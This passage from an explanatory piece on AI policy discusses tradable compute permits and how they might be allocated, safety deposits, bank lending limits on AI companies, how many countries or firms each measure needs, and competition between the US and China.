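Suppose companies A and B must each cut their compute use by 10 units, which would cost A $10m and B $30m. If they can trade permits, A can cut 20 units for $20m and sell its 10 spare permits to B, which pays $20m for them instead of spending $30m on its own cuts. Total use falls by 20 units either way, but trading halves the combined cost from $40m to $20m. The regulator doesn't need to know which company can save compute more cheaply, because the permit price gives both a reason to find out.

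#### Who gets the first permits?

In the example, each company's permits are based on what it used before:

permits = 0.9 × past use

Allocating compute permits by past use, which economists call grandfathering, favours companies that already use a lot of compute. A newcomer has no past use, so it must buy all its permits from competitors. A leading developer might even buy permits it didn't need so that rivals couldn't have them. Companies that expected such a scheme would also have a reason to build quickly, because using more compute before it began would entitle them to more permits.

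A regulator could instead set a benchmark for how much compute a task should take, and give each company permits equal to the benchmark multiplied by its output. If the benchmark is 0.9 units per million answers, a company that uses 100 units to produce 100 million answers receives 90 permits. Efficient companies do well under this rule, and newcomers receive permits as they grow. But if the company doubles its output, it receives 180 permits. Using them all would mean 10% less compute per answer but 80% more in total. Benchmarking therefore caps total compute only if the regulator also fixes the overall number of permits.

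Bornstein and Bedi mainly want to cut emissions and help academics and small companies compete. Their scheme covers the use of models after training, so developers could move the chips they save into training. The cap might then reduce pollution from using models while speeding up training. A regulator who wanted to slow research would need to cover both uses, which brings back the problem of checking what each chip is doing.

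Deposits could reward safety directly. Bornstein and Bedi suggest that a developer could pay a deposit and get it back with interest if its model caused no safety problems for a set period. This would give the developer a reason to be careful even after an auditor has left. But a deposit small enough for a new company to afford would give Google little incentive to be careful, and no deposit could cover the cost of a catastrophe.

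### Lenders and investors

Financial rules can limit how much companies build with outside funding. They make sense if credit is driving the boom, but they would do little about a race among companies rich enough to fund their own construction.

Disclosure is the mildest option. A regulator could require each company to publish one list of its debts, future leases and guarantees for other companies' debts, along with the revenue it gets from customers it has financed. The lists would include Meta's rent in El Paso and Nvidia's guarantees, for example. Disclosure would change how much companies build only if investors had misjudged the risk. Even if companies built just as much, pension funds and banks would know better what they were buying.

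A limit on each bank's total lending to AI companies would go further. International banking standards already stop large banks from lending more than a quarter of their core capital to one borrower or group of connected borrowers. But a bank with $100bn of core capital could still lend $20bn to each of five unconnected AI companies. If demand for AI collapsed and the bank lost 40% on all five loans, it would lose $40bn. If its total AI lending were limited to 30% of core capital, it could lend only $30bn and would lose $12bn.

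Such a limit could push borrowers towards private credit funds, which are not banks. It would also favour companies that can fund construction from their own income, so the hyperscalers might gain an even larger share of the world's compute. Some useful data centres would never open because their developers could not raise the money.

A limit set early in a boom can prevent dangerous debts from building up. But many lenders were already pulling back in autumn 2026, and a sudden new limit then could have stopped companies from refinancing old loans and caused the defaults it was meant to prevent. Regulators could reduce that danger by applying the limit only to new projects and phasing it in over several years.

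### How many have to take part?

Some of these measures work when one company or country acts alone, while others achieve little until every serious competitor joins.

| Measure | Who needs to take part | How others could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety audits | One developer can start | Rivals release unsafe models |
| Incident hotline | The two governments concerned | One side hides its incidents |
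| Limit on research speed | Every developer near the front | An outsider takes the lead |
| Controls on advanced chips | The few countries that make chips and chipmaking machines | Smugglers, or a new chip industry |
| Limits on grid connections | One state, if it wants to protect its own grid | Other places host the data centres |
| Tax or cap on compute | Most countries with large data centres | Countries outside attract the builders |
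| Lending limits | Regulators of the main lenders | Unregulated funds lend instead |

China is the main difficulty for a limit on research speed. If Chinese developers are about six months behind and keep up their pace, an American slowdown that delays progress by more than six months would put them ahead. But they would also have less to copy if American developers slowed down. How long America could slow down alone without falling behind depends on how much of China's progress comes from its own research.

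A limit on computing capacity could begin without China's agreement. The United States hosts most of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, and its export rules affect many of the rest, so it could restrain most of today's compute. It would have to limit chip exports as well as American data centres, or the chips would go abroad.

The American government is using its power over chips to stay ahead of China while encouraging more building at home. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States would not allow any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.
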